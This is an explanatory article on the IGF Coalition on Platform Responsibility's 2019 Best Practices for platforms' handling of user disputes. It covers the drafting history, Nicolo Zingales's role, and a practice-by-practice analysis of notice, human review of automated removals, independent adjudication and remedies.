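# Nicolo Zingales and the Platform Responsibility Coalition's Best Practices on the Right to an Effective Remedy

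## Who wrote the Best Practices, and how

The IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility's *Best Practices on Platforms’ Implementation of the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2019), or the Best Practices, sets out 26 numbered practices for companies that run social networks, marketplaces and other online platforms. It covers adverse measures, which are actions a platform takes against a user, such as removing a post or suspending an account, and what the company owes a user who disputes one. Either staff or an automated system may make these decisions. The IGF is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations forum on internet policy whose recommendations are not binding. Legal scholars Luca Belli and Nicolo Zingales coordinated the drafting in 2018 and early 2019.

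To use a platform, a user accepts its terms of service, a contract that includes linked policies such as community guidelines. The private company that runs the platform writes these terms, decides whether a post breaks them, and hears the user's complaint if it removes the post. The coalition's founders started from this problem in 2014. In their application to the forum, titled *Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility (DC PR)*, they compared terms of service to the law of the land and pointed to two differences. A platform applies the same terms to users in many countries, and the constitutional guarantees that restrain national authorities do not restrain the company when it enforces those terms.

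### A duty of states, applied to companies

The right to an effective remedy comes from human rights law. Article 2.3 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires each state to ensure that a person whose rights were violated can have the complaint decided and the harm put right. The treaty binds states, not platforms, so a suspended user cannot simply hold the company to article 2.3.

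To apply human rights standards to companies, the coalition relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. In *Recommendations on Terms of Service & Human Rights*, Belli, De Filippi and Zingales (2015) interpreted the framework behind these principles to mean that states have the main duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and both must provide remedies. In practice, a company should commit publicly to human rights, examine how its business affects them, and have a process for repairing any harm it causes or contributes to.

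A "responsibility" in this sense is weaker than a legal duty, as Belli and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that international human rights law does not traditionally treat private actors as duty-bearers and applies to them only through the laws of the countries where they operate. They argued for minimum standards and voluntary practices at the international level because those national laws do not always implement the rights adequately. The Best Practices likewise use the name of a right that people hold against states for a list of expectations for companies, which users can enforce only if a national law or the company's own contract requires the same thing.

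### The coalition and its 2015 Recommendations

"Dynamic coalitions" do much of the IGF's work between its yearly meetings. They are volunteer groups that each focus on a single issue and are open to academics, advocates, companies and officials. The forum's secretariat approved the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility (DCPR) in spring 2014, as its three founders reported in a MediaLaws article. The founders were Belli, then a doctoral candidate in Paris; Primavera De Filippi, a researcher in Paris who was also affiliated with the Berkman Center for Internet and Society; and Zingales, then at Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

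Their first, more ambitious plan was to write model contract clauses that platforms could copy into their terms of service. Each clause would have a label like those of the Creative Commons licences, so that users could see at a glance which companies had adopted it. The first clauses would deal with content removal, and the drafters would begin by collecting the clauses platforms already used for removing posts and for challenging a removal. The outputs listed on the coalition's Internet Governance Forum page do not include the model clauses by name. The survey of existing clauses did take place four years later, as the groundwork for the Best Practices.

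In the meantime the coalition wrote general recommendations. Zingales and Belli (2014), in *Report of the “inception” meeting at the 2014 IGF*, recorded that participants at the first meeting in Istanbul wanted platforms to give users a right to be heard and an effective remedy before an impartial body. Where terms of service offered a way to seek redress, for example over harassment or copyright, the procedures followed no common standard and lacked transparency.

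The 2015 Recommendations took up privacy, freedom of expression and due process, and the section on due process is the direct ancestor of the Best Practices. In it Belli and colleagues set out the core of the right to be heard:

- an independent and impartial process;
- notice of the allegations and the basic evidence, with a chance to comment on them;
- a decision with reasons.

The Best Practices also called for a system of appeal. Platforms should offer alternative dispute resolution, meaning ways to settle a dispute outside court such as mediation or arbitration, but these should never replace the courts.

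In their *Report of the annual DCPR meeting, held at the 2015 IGF*, Zingales and Belli (2015) noted that Marcel Leonardi of Google called the Recommendations an important step forward but objected that they seemed designed for big companies and could hold back innovation among small ones. The coalition did not resolve this objection in the Best Practices, which contain no lighter rules for small platforms, although the drafters wrote that they had taken the viability of platforms' business models into account.

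Governments were a second audience. Belli and Zingales (2019), in *Platform Values*, wrote that many points in the coalition's document also appear in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2*, a non-binding text on internet intermediaries that its Committee of Ministers addressed to member states in March 2018. The two texts closely resemble each other on at least one point. The coalition had asked platforms not to impose waivers of class actions or other hindrances to justice, "such as mandatory jurisdiction outside the place of residence" of the user. The Council of Europe asks them not to include waivers of rights or hindrances to remedies, giving mandatory jurisdiction outside the user's country of residence as its first example.

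The Committee of Ministers lists many instruments it relied on, but the coalition's Recommendations are not among them. However, a Council of Europe official spoke at the coalition's 2015 meeting, and the Council of Europe co-sponsored a study of terms of service that included the Recommendations as an annex. Some borrowing therefore seems likely, though nobody has documented how much.

### From a call for members to a final text

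The Council of Europe had said in general terms that platforms should offer prompt, impartial review and real redress, but it gave less detail on procedure. The coalition's members had already decided to work on procedure. At their fourth annual meeting, at the IGF in December 2017, they presented an edited book on platform regulation, and many participants wanted to move on to concrete guidance about disputes.

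In March 2018 the coordinators called for people to join a working group. Eighteen had joined by 17 May, when the coalition met at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Under the plan described in the IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility's *DCPR RightsCon Meeting Report* (2018), each member would choose two or three platforms and review their dispute procedures with a common template, so that the results could be compared. Anyone in the coalition could comment on the draft template until 7 June, and newcomers could still join the group. The final list of contributors has seventeen names, including twelve of the eighteen who had joined by the May meeting and five new ones.

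The reviewers worked from the terms of service that were publicly available in July 2018. The coordinators also asked them to test the procedures "to the extent possible" by simulating a dispute. The group then drafted its practices by merging the solutions from these reviews that seemed to protect users best. Where it found no good model in any company's terms, it wrote its own wording. In the final text, 24 of the 26 practices come with a quotation from a platform's terms or a reviewer's note on them. These examples cover fifteen services, including Twitter, which appears most often, under nine practices. None of them covers Facebook.

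This method gives good evidence of what companies promised their users in the summer of 2018, but almost none of how often users who appealed got a fair hearing or had a post restored. Simulated disputes could have filled part of that gap, but in the final text the IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility does not report how many the reviewers ran or how they ended. The clearest sign of first-hand testing is beside practice 22, where an example from WordPress is based on "the analyst’s personal experience". Not every quoted clause is a model to copy. Amazon's clause imposing compulsory arbitration, with an exception for small claims, appears next to the practice that rejects it. "Best practice" here means what the drafters judged that users need, which was only sometimes something a company was already doing.

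Two versions of the document are in circulation, so quotations from it need a date. The IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility opened the first for public comment on the IGF's website in October 2018. This draft has 25 practices and a longer title that includes the words "due process safeguards". The coalition discussed it at the IGF in Paris on 13 November, when the deadline for comments was 30 November. The coordinators later extended the deadline to 31 December. In February 2019 they sent a revised text to the coalition's mailing list for a last round of comments, and nobody objected, so they call the final 2019 text a consensus document. That describes the procedure fairly, but the lack of objections is little evidence of how many people read the text closely.

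The coalition added a final practice on measures such as public apologies and reworded many of the others. It also changed the legal basis. The 2018 draft cites the Covenant, article 8 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and articles 6 and 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The final text names only the Covenant and refers to "several regional" instruments.

Belli and Zingales announced the Best Practices in April 2019 on the mailing list of the IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility. The document is labelled Outcome Document No. 3. It appeared again as an annex to a special issue of *Computer Law & Security Review*, which the two edited for the coalition's fifth anniversary and presented at the IGF in Berlin on 27 November 2019.

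### What Zingales did

Zingales co-founded the coalition, coordinated the Best Practices with Belli, and moderated the Paris session where the draft had its main public discussion. In the transcript of that session, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018* (2018), Belli speaks of "the coalition that Nico and I created four years ago". This description omits De Filippi, who signed the application as the third coordinator but is not among the contributors to the Best Practices.

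The published record does not show who wrote which clause, or how much of the text is Zingales's own. The final text lists its seventeen contributors alphabetically. Marta Cantero Gamito, another member of the working group, presented the practices on dispute resolution in Paris and may also have drafted them. The 2018 draft lists only sixteen names. It omits Rolf Weber, who had belonged to the group since at least May 2018, so even the list of names is only a rough guide to who did the work. It is safest to treat the Best Practices as a collective document that Zingales helped to start and steer.

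Zingales studied law at Bologna and took a doctorate in international economic law at Bocconi University in 2013, according to FGV Direito Rio's *Nicolo Zingales* page. He was at the University of Sussex when the coalition discussed the draft in Paris and had moved to the University of Leeds by the time the special issue appeared. He is now a professor at the law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, where Belli also teaches. Belli still coordinates the coalition, now with Yasmin Curzi of the same school.

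### "Shall" and "should"

The drafters took the distinction between "shall" and "should" from the 2015 Recommendations. "Shall" marks a minimum standard of due process that every platform has to meet, while "should" marks a recommendation for platforms that want to act as responsibly as possible. Neither word has legal force, since the coalition cannot bind anyone. By the coalition's standards, a company that ignores a "should" may still be treating its users acceptably, but one that ignores a "shall" is not. Many practices use both words, and the final text sometimes has "shall" where the 2018 draft had "should".

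The practices fall into four groups, which roughly follow the course of a dispute.

| Group | Practices | Subject | Practices with at least one minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | Rules and reporting tools in place before any dispute | 5 of 6 |
| B | 7–11 | Notice of an adverse measure and the chance to contest it | 4 of 5 |
| C | 12–20 | How the dispute is heard and decided | 5 of 9 |
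| D | 21–26 | Carrying out the remedy | 0 of 6 |

Fourteen of the 26 practices contain a minimum standard, not counting a stray "shall" inside an example in practice 8. The Best Practices set minimum standards for clear rules, notice and the right to contest a decision. But the six practices in the last group, on carrying out a remedy, are only recommendations, including those on reviewing measures already in force and on who pays. This is odd for a document about effective remedies, because a platform could meet every minimum standard without adopting any of the six.

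## Rules, notice and the chance to contest a decision

The first eleven practices cover the period from when a user opens an account to when the user contests a decision. Practices 2, 6, 9, 10 and 11 use "shall" throughout. Practices 3 and 8 are only recommendations, and the other four combine "shall" with recommendations.

### Registration and anonymity

Under practice 1, platforms should require people to register before they post or interact with others. The drafters assumed that platforms would collect complete and accurate details at registration, but platforms shall not make users publish those details or use a real name in public. Platforms should also refuse accounts that mislead others about who the user is or whom the user represents, though obvious parody of public figures is acceptable.

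The final text adds a minimum standard under which platforms shall share user information with third parties, including governments, only when a court order justifies it. In the 2018 draft, the IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility kept a user's details off the public profile but set no limit on passing them to others. The new rule is also stricter than the 2015 Recommendations, in which Belli and colleagues asked for "a valid form of legal process" before a platform hands data to a government.

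Taken literally, practice 1 is too strict. It covers every third party, so a marketplace would need a court order to give a buyer's address to a courier. It is also hard to reconcile with practice 5, under which platforms should have a procedure for both routine and emergency police requests for account data. Practice 1 has no exception for an emergency that leaves no time to go to court.

One objection to practice 1 is that compulsory registration with accurate details weakens anonymity, because the platform then holds a record linking each pseudonym to a person. David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, concluded in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2015) that anonymity deserves strong protection because it enables people to exercise those freedoms. In a passage in Internet Society's *Strong Support From The UN Special Rapporteur David Kaye For Anonymity*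 (2015), he also urged states not to make identification a condition of access to online services. That advice was for states, but a company that demands accurate details creates the same kind of record.

The coalition would let users post under a pseudonym even when the platform knows who they are, and would require a court order before the platform reveals their identity. This addresses much of the harm that Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, attributed to real-name rules, which had exposed pseudonymous bloggers and activists to physical danger and blocked the accounts of drag performers and people with unconventional names. Kaye preferred narrow rules against impersonation, and practice 1 includes such a rule.

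The answer does not help a dissident whose country's courts will readily sign the order, or a user whose details leak. Collecting less data would help both, and the 2015 Recommendations had included limiting collection to what is directly relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Twitter's clause, which the coalition quotes beside practice 1, is closer to that approach because Twitter asked for an email address or phone number and accepted a pseudonym as the display name. Registration is only a "should", so a platform that lets people post without accurate details still meets the minimum standards.

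### Content rules, stored data and changed terms

Under practice 2, a platform that restricts content shall explain in detail in its terms of service what content it accepts. The coalition lists categories that a platform may prohibit, including spam, pornography, incitement to violence, discrimination and "shocking" content, and the platform shall define these clearly.

The final text changed this practice in two ways. The general demand for detailed rules went from a "should" in the 2018 draft to a "shall", and the coalition added that platforms shall bear human rights in mind, particularly freedom of expression, when they write these rules. The draft dealt only with clarity, but a clear rule can still be repressive, such as a ban on criticising the government. The addition gives users a ground for objecting to the rule itself, though a weak one, because a company can bear human rights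 in mind and still keep the rule.

Detailed rules can still leave users unable to predict what a platform will remove. LinkedIn's long clause beside practice 2 prohibits, among many other things, presenting "untrue or unverified facts" as true, which could cover much early news reporting. Kaye found similar problems in Twitter's ban on behaviour that incites fear about a protected group. He advised companies to publish real or detailed hypothetical cases showing how they apply their rules, a step that practice 2 does not include.

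Everything in Practice 3, on stored data, is a recommendation. Platforms should keep personal data only as long as the original purpose requires, which includes keeping what they need to resolve disputes or explain why they removed a post. A user who appeals therefore has some interest in the platform not deleting everything immediately. In 2015, Belli and colleagues set a limit of 180 days, unless a law provided for longer storage. Neither Practice 3 nor the Airbnb clause beside it sets a limit.

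When a platform changes its terms, it should give at least 30 days' notice (practice 4). The minimum standard is looser. Users must have a chance to review the changes before they take effect, and the platform must announce them on its service and, where practicable, by email. Changes cannot be retroactive.

The length of the notice can matter a great deal. The blogging platform Medium changed its rules on 7 February 2018, according to Cohen's *Publishing Platform Medium Suspends ‘Alt-Right’ Accounts*. The new rules allowed it to consider what users did elsewhere. Two weeks later, Engadget's *Medium suspends alt-right trolls following major rules change* (2018) suggested that this rule could explain why Medium had suspended three far-right figures. If so, and if Medium had not announced the change in advance, the three had less than half the recommended time to adjust. It is also unclear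 whether applying a new rule to old conduct counts as "retroactive" under practice 4. WordPress's terms settled a related point by applying the old version to any dispute that arose before the change. Wikipedia went further than the practice by inviting users to comment on proposed changes for at least 30 days.

### Reporting abuse and going to court

Under practice 5, platforms must let users report behaviour that breaks the terms of service, either by flagging it or by filling in a form. The form, where relevant, must ask for the reporter's email address, the type of violation, the username of the account, a link to the post and any supporting material. It need not ask the reporter to explain why the post breaks a rule or to confirm that the report is honest. Medium, by contrast, required people reporting copyright infringement to declare a good-faith belief, to state that their information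 was accurate and to confirm, under penalty of perjury, that they were authorised to act for the copyright owner. False reports are a problem. Kaye noted that people had used flags to press platforms into removing content supportive of sexual minorities and Muslims.

For some reports, platforms should also have a "notice-and-counter-notice" procedure, in which the person who posted the content can answer the complaint. The final text explicitly applies this procedure to removal requests based on the terms of service, which include ordinary reports of abuse. This recommendation went well beyond what companies were doing. The LinkedIn clause beside the practice offers counter-notices only for copyright, and Kaye found very few such procedures outside copyright.

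Under practice 6, users shall also have the right to sue, and to join class actions, in their own jurisdiction. The 2018 draft required this right to be available wherever a platform had a considerable user base, for example more than 500,000 people. In the final text, the test is whether the platform targets the country, for example by using its language, currency or internet domain.

The new test helps users in small countries. Iceland has fewer than 500,000 inhabitants, so no platform could have reached the draft's example figure there. Users can also check a website's language and currency, while only the company may know how many users it has in a country. But the test could leave some users worse off, since a platform might have a million users in a country without adapting its service to them. The coalition does not quote any company's terms alongside practice 6, and its use of "shall"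 cannot give a court jurisdiction.

### A reported post

An invented case helps explain the next five practices. Ana writes an angry post about a local politician. Another user reports it as abusive, and the platform plans to remove it and suspend Ana's account.

Before it does either, the platform shall as a general rule notify Ana and explain the specific grounds (practice 7). Removal and suspension are separate adverse measures, so Ana needs to know the grounds for each. The coalition does not define "specific grounds", but a useful yardstick had appeared in May 2018. Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018), in *The Santa Clara Principles*, set out what a notice of removal or suspension should contain at a minimum:

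- a link, an excerpt or other information that identifies the content;
- the exact clause that the platform believes the user broke;
- how the platform detected the content, usually without naming the person who reported it;
- how to appeal.

Nicolas Suzor, one of the authors, also contributed to the Best Practices. A message telling Ana only that the post "violates our community guidelines" would not meet this standard.

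The platform should then let Ana contest the measures before it carries them out (practice 8). This is the weakest point in the sequence, because practice 7 sets no minimum time between the notice and the measure, and the chance to reply is only a recommendation. A platform could email Ana, remove the post a minute later and still meet the minimum standards. In 2015, Belli and colleagues described the right to be heard before an adverse decision as one of the essential principles of due process.

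The clauses beside these two practices would not protect Ana either. In its clause, Twitter promises to try to notify users of legal requests about their accounts, which are different from ordinary reports of abuse. Kaye pointed out that Twitter's general terms allowed it to suspend an account "at any time for any or no reason". The first half of Medium's clause is a model for practice 8. It told users that Medium might email them to ask for an explanation and that it wanted to understand the context. The second half cancels this by reserving the right to remove content or suspend accounts "without notice, for any reason". Medium (2020) still reserved the right to suspend users "with or without notice" in its terms of September 2020, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, recorded the same wording in July 2026.

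Practice 9 requires the platform to always notify Ana again after removing the post and suspending the account, and to give specific grounds. Practice 10 requires it to always let Ana contest the decision. The coalition does not specify how the notice should reach a suspended user, although it asks platforms to give notice of changed terms by email as well as on the platform. YouTube's clause promised both an email and an alert, but its examples of reasons were as broad as "sexual content or violence". YouTube now tells creators on a help page that the email will name the policy they violated.

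Twitter allowed users to appeal permanent suspensions. Under its clause, Twitter would identify the violated policy when it rejected an appeal, which is too late to help the user write the appeal. Instagram's clause covers only copyright and trademark removals, so it would not help Ana.

Finally, the platform shall clearly state the time limit for contesting a measure (practice 11). The coalition sets no minimum, so a one-hour limit would satisfy the wording but not the stated aim of making contestation effective. On this practice, the reviewer noted that Twitter mentioned a time limit only for copyright disputes. It applied only to the person who had complained, who had 10 business days after a counter-notice to show that they were seeking a court order. Ana would find no deadline, so she could not tell whether an appeal six months later would still count.

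### When the content is urgent

Suppose that Ana's post gives the politician's home address and calls on readers to attack the house that evening. Under practice 8, the platform should take temporary action immediately. The 2018 draft instead recommended that platforms always hear the user first, which would have left the post online while the platform waited for Ana's reply.

| Step | Ordinary report | Urgent case |
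|---|---|---|
| Notice before the measure | Shall (practice 7) | Platform may skip it under a narrow exception, which its terms should explain (practice 7) |
| Chance to contest before the measure | Should (practice 8) | Platform should act first, temporarily (practice 8) |
| Notice after the measure | Shall (practice 9) | Shall (practice 9) |
| Chance to contest after the measure | Shall (practice 10) | Shall (practice 10) |
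| Stated time limit for contesting | Shall (practice 11) | Shall (practice 11) |

The word "temporary" means that the platform still owes Ana a proper decision, although the coalition does not say how soon. The word makes less sense for the coalition's other example, child abuse imagery, which no platform should restore. Each measure also has to be urgent in its own right. Removing the post may be enough to end the danger, and the platform can then hear Ana before it suspends the account.

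Large platforms might object that they cannot hear every user before making a decision, even in ordinary cases. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of the coalition's 2018 session in Paris, Suzor estimated that content moderation involves tens of millions of decisions a week, and that even 98% accuracy would mean tens or hundreds of thousands of mistakes. When an audience member asked how to achieve safeguards that are expensive for platforms, Zingales called it "the one‑billion dollar question". Natalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a project that assesses companies' human rights commitments, replied that platforms have this responsibility whatever it costs.

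Maréchal's reply does not explain how a platform could read so many objections before acting. The split between practices 7 and 8 partly answers this, because software can easily send a notice, while a person may have to weigh a reply. A later proposal to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly was narrower. In *Regulating content moderation on social media to safeguard freedom of expression*, Grippo (2025) called for all users to receive prompt notice with reasons, but only for content from the press or other media would the platform have to give reasons and a chance to reply before it acted.

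## Human review, independent adjudication and the remedy

Practice 15 is the main rule on automated decisions. The 2018 draft by the IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility required human review before a platform answered a request for content removal. The final text requires human review only before permanent deletion. It also gives users the right to challenge an automated deletion and to have an independent expert or panel review the decision. The whole practice is a minimum standard.

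### What software may do alone

The new wording allows software to hide Ana's post within seconds of a report, and an employee can decide later whether to delete it permanently. Under the draft, the post would have stayed online until a person had looked at the report. Practice 8 recommends that platforms act before hearing the user only in urgent cases, but it is not a minimum standard. A platform that sends the required notices can therefore hide every reported post before hearing from the user.

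The final text gives people who report abuse less protection than the draft did. The draft required human review of every answer to a request, including a refusal, so a person had to look at a report before the platform rejected it. Under the final text, software can reject the report on its own.

Practice 15 sets no maximum length for a temporary removal, so a platform could hide a post for months without "permanently" deleting it. It also sets no standard for the human review, so an employee who looks at a post for three seconds and confirms the software's choice has arguably reviewed it.

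The duty of human review leaves a larger gap for content that a platform finds on its own, because it applies to platforms that "receive requests for content removal". TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide from April to June 2026, 99.5% of them before any user had reported them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Read literally, practice 15 would require human review for very few of these removals. Uploaders could still challenge an automated deletion afterwards, since that right does not depend on a removal request.

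Practice 15 does not mention demotion, in which a platform leaves a post online but shows it to fewer people, or account suspension, which can remove many posts at once. In a quarterly report available by March 2025, YouTube counted about 9.5 million videos removed individually and another 54.2 million removed because it had terminated their channels.

Beside practice 15, the coalition quotes a YouTube figure from 2018 that 74.2% of videos "are removed before any views thanks to automated flagging". The figure is dated and easy to misread. The closest match on YouTube's page of corrections is 74.1%, for January to March 2018. That was a share of the videos that software had flagged first, which were about 7.1 million of the 9.8 million removed. By these original figures, which YouTube later revised, videos that software flagged first and that were removed before any views made up about 53%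 of all removals.

Flagging a video is also different from deciding to remove it. In April 2018, YouTube wrote that machines had flagged videos "for review" and that machine learning meant more people reviewing content. The 74.2% figure is therefore evidence of how quickly YouTube found and removed videos, but not of how often software made the final decision.

### The debate in Paris

The stricter draft was still open for comment when the coalition met in Paris in November 2018, and Marta Cantero Gamito defended the draft's rule on human review. Digital Watch's *Platform responsibility* (2018) summarised her reason as the need for trust and human accountability when platforms remove content or deactivate accounts.

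Natalie Maréchal made a similar argument in the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum session *DC Platform Responsibility* (2018). She said that people who deploy an AI system delegate decisions to it but remain responsible, because nobody can hold the system itself to account. For choices about which advertisement or post to show a user, she wanted people to oversee the system as a whole, because no company could have staff check every choice.

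Nicolas Suzor argued that, given the number of decisions, courts are far too expensive for everyday content moderation and due process needs a new design. Users would first have a cheap appeal that works for very large numbers of cases, and some disputes could then go to a higher body, perhaps a court. Suzor also saw a trade-off between attention to context and both speed and consistency. Software can apply patterns from past cases very consistently, he said, but it misses context that its training data does not capture.

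That last point fairly described moderation software in 2018. Today's language models are much better at recognising a joke or a quotation, so the accuracy argument for human review is probably weaker now. The accountability argument is unaffected, because it would apply even to software that made fewer mistakes than people.

Even at the 98% accuracy Suzor estimates, a platform that makes 10 million decisions in a week would get 200,000 wrong. Some of those errors would leave harmful posts online, and the rest would remove harmless ones.

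Under Practice 15, anyone who challenges an automated deletion would get a review by an independent expert. Suppose that all 200,000 errors were wrongful deletions, that every affected user asked for a review, and that each review took half an hour. With one expert per case, the reviews would take 100,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 2,500 people. Panels of three would require 7,500 people. Appeals from users whose posts the platform had removed correctly would add to the total.

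TikTok's recent error rate in the European Union is close to Suzor's assumption. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* reported that the company removed about 112 million items there between July and December 2025, and that its systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. If that rate held for all roughly 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million were mistakes. Appeals can correct some such errors. According to allAfrica, TikTok restored around 6.3 million videos worldwide after successful appeals in the second quarter of 2026, about 3% of the number it removed that quarter.

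TikTok has also been reducing its number of human moderators. It had 6,354 for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. In that half-year, 94.1% of its removals in the EU involved no human review.

The audience member from the University of Sussex who asked in Paris about cost argued that platforms had taken revenue away from journalism without hiring skilled people to do the checking journalists used to do. The questioner said regulators should therefore make platforms show that they have enough staff, and not just workers earning a dollar an hour to tick boxes. Maréchal replied that the expense did not matter, because the companies earn billions from data about their users and so, in her view, have to deal with the effects on those users' rights.

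This is a good answer to who should pay, but it leaves open where a platform would find thousands of independent experts and how independent they would remain once most of their income came from that platform. The coalition does not explain in the final text why it relaxed the rule on human review, but the result is close to what Suzor proposed. Software can act first, employees check before a deletion becomes permanent, and independent experts hear the users who object.

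### Disputes between users

Practices 12 to 14 are recommendations. Under practice 12, a platform should give users a way to settle disputes with one another, separate from the procedure for disputes with the platform.

Airbnb's procedure for security deposits shows how this can work. A host who makes a claim sends Airbnb documents and then contacts the guest through its Resolution Center. The guest has 72 hours to reply. If the guest agrees, Airbnb sends the host the payment, usually within five to seven business days. A guest who disagrees can ask Airbnb to mediate and must explain why the claim is wrong. Airbnb then allows another 72 hours for a response. It told users it would resolve most claims within a week.

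Such a procedure works only if both sides take part. Cantero Gamito suggested in Paris that a platform could delist traders who did not respond meaningfully to a guest's claim. The coalition did not add this suggestion to practice 12.

Practice 13 is meant to help people who receive notice of a dispute and do not understand it. The platform should explain what the request means and how the user can respond. It should also offer further help, for example through a customer service channel or contact details for relevant non-governmental organisations. Twitter referred users who faced a legal request in the United States to the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, but it only advised users elsewhere to try a local lawyers' association or law school. A moderator of the Paris session also noticed this gap.

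Under practice 14, the platform should tell the complainant about any counter-notice or other defence, so that they can answer it. If Ana replied that her post was fair criticism, the platform would tell the person who reported it. LinkedIn did something similar, but only for copyright. If the complainant did not go to court within 10 business days of receiving the counter-notice, LinkedIn would restore the content.

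### An independent adjudicator

For disputes between a user and the platform, practice 16 contains a minimum standard: the platform shall provide alternative dispute resolution. The 2018 draft gave arbitration as an example and no further detail. In the final text, the IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility dropped the example and called for a flexible procedure that follows generally accepted rules. It recommended that these rules cover at least:

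- how to appoint the adjudicator;
- the independence and qualifications that adjudicators need;
- a choice between one adjudicator and a panel of three;
- the right to be heard, equal treatment, access to information and good faith.

Independent adjudication fills part of the gap in practice 15. No person has to approve the suspension of Ana's account beforehand, but she could take the suspension to an adjudicator afterwards.

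The items on the list are only recommendations, so a platform could meet the minimum standard in practice 16 without guaranteeing even the right to be heard. Practice 19 partly makes up for this by requiring platforms to ensure that adjudication meets established standards of independence and impartiality, for example by using the rules of a recognised mediation or arbitration association. The draft mentioned only arbitration associations. Neither version settles who chooses the adjudicator. This matters because an adjudicator who wants more work has a reason to please the platform, which may have thousands of cases while each user has only one.

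None of the clauses quoted beside practice 16 promised an individual user an independent adjudicator. Wikimedia encouraged people to use its projects' own dispute procedures, and Tumblr encouraged them to contact it. Snapchat provided for arbitration only with businesses, in English before a single arbitrator in London.

Under practice 17, alternative dispute resolution should not replace litigation or be a compulsory step before it, and users shall always have a meaningful opportunity to opt out. Amazon's compulsory arbitration clause, quoted beside the practice, does not meet these requirements.

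eBay's clause is a closer case. New users could reject arbitration, but only by posting a written notice to an address in Utah within 30 days of first accepting the user agreement. Few people would think about arbitration before they had a dispute, so this was hardly a meaningful opportunity.

Amazon and eBay appear again beside practice 19, this time as examples of impartial adjudication. Both used the rules of the American Arbitration Association, and Amazon let users choose a hearing by telephone, in writing or in person in their home county. This does not contradict the earlier mention, because users need both a fair arbitrator and a free choice about whether to arbitrate, and having one does not make up for lacking the other.

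Platforms should also set a reasonable time limit for resolving a dispute, for example 30 days, which the two sides can agree to extend (practice 18). Lyft's clause, quoted beside it, gave 30 days for informal negotiation before arbitration began, so a final decision could take much longer. Even 30 days may be too long for Ana, because if the local election is in two weeks, a decision to restore the post will come too late. Practice 18 also covers old claims, for which a platform might set a limit of a year. Tumblr's terms permanently barred any claim that a user did not file within a year.

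Practice 20 requires the platform to give the parties enough reasons to understand the adjudicator's decision. It is odd to place this duty on the platform, which is one side of the dispute, instead of on the adjudicator. The platform should also publish an up-to-date list of the factors it considers when it applies its terms. Twitter's list included whether a post targeted a particular person or group, who had reported it, the user's history, the severity of the violation and the public interest. With such a list, Ana could argue that criticism of a politician is in the public interest. But practice 20 does not call for publishing decisions, so she could not point to how an adjudicator had treated a similar post.

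### Carrying out the remedy

Practices 21 to 26 set no minimum standards for the remedy and do not mention restoring a post, reopening an account or paying compensation. None of the 26 practices expressly requires a platform to carry out the adjudicator's decision. A platform could therefore meet every minimum standard and still keep Ana suspended after an independent panel had ruled in her favour and given full reasons.

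Under Practice 21, platforms should make clear, in their terms and their actions, where a remedy applies. Twitter removed content worldwide if it broke Twitter's rules, but withheld it only in the country concerned if it broke a local law. A company's rule could therefore have a wider effect than a national court's order. Practice 21 does not rule this out, since it calls only for clarity.

Users should also be able to request temporary measures while a dispute is pending (practice 22). For Ana, that could mean getting the account back until the adjudicator decides, which would reduce the harm of a 30-day wait. The draft contained only this recommendation. The final text adds that practice 16 applies to these requests too, with the necessary changes, so an independent adjudicator should decide them. The only useful example the reviewers found was of a measure that restricted content rather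 than restoring access. WordPress sometimes suspended a blog or post in response to a report.

Practice 23 recommends a review of measures the platform has already carried out. The user should be able to dispute the facts and argue that the decision was inconsistent with the platform's published factors. The final text calls this a "right to appeal", although it remains a recommendation. Platforms should also reconsider a measure when circumstances change. Twitter, for example, had restored content after a higher court accepted an objection to an order, or after an order expired.

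The practice does not expressly let users challenge the rule itself. In its policy, Airbnb likewise promised to review disputed decisions, but not the definitions in its standards. If a platform banned all criticism of politicians, Ana could argue that the post was not criticism, but might have no way to argue that the ban was wrong.

Practice 24 recommends flexible rules on costs. These "may" include an amount below which the platform reimburses the user's fees, and they "should" include penalties for frivolous claims. The coalition recommends penalties for users more firmly than help with their costs. eBay offered to pay all arbitration fees for claims worth $10,000 or less, but users had to repay them if the arbitrator found the claim frivolous. Amazon had a similar rule. Such thresholds suit a dispute over a purchase better than one over a deleted post, which may have no monetary value.

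Under Practice 25, platforms should explain the consequences of repeated violations and how these differ by type of violation. They should count only established violations, not accusations. YouTube's clause set out a clear scale, in which a second strike within three months stopped a user from posting for two weeks and a third ended the account.

Counting only established violations protects people from organised false reporting, because ten complaints about Ana would not by themselves make her a repeat offender. However, the coalition does not say when a violation is established. If an automated removal counts as soon as the time for an appeal runs out, a user could lose their account over three software errors they failed to notice.

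Under practice 26, which the coalition added to the 2018 draft, platforms should be able to add measures such as public apologies or a commitment to review internal policies where these would repair the harm better. The coalition presents this as part of platforms' "corporate social responsibility", which it says includes repairing any harm to human rights that they cause or contribute to. It quotes no company's terms alongside this practice.

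Such measures matter most when the harm goes beyond one user's post. In Paris, Maréchal asked what remedy Facebook could possibly provide in Myanmar, where she held the company responsible for aiding ethnic cleansing. An appeal over a single post would do little for the victims. A change of policy could help prevent similar harm, but practice 26 lets the company decide what to change and assigns nobody to check that it does so.

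## How later rules in Europe and Brazil compare

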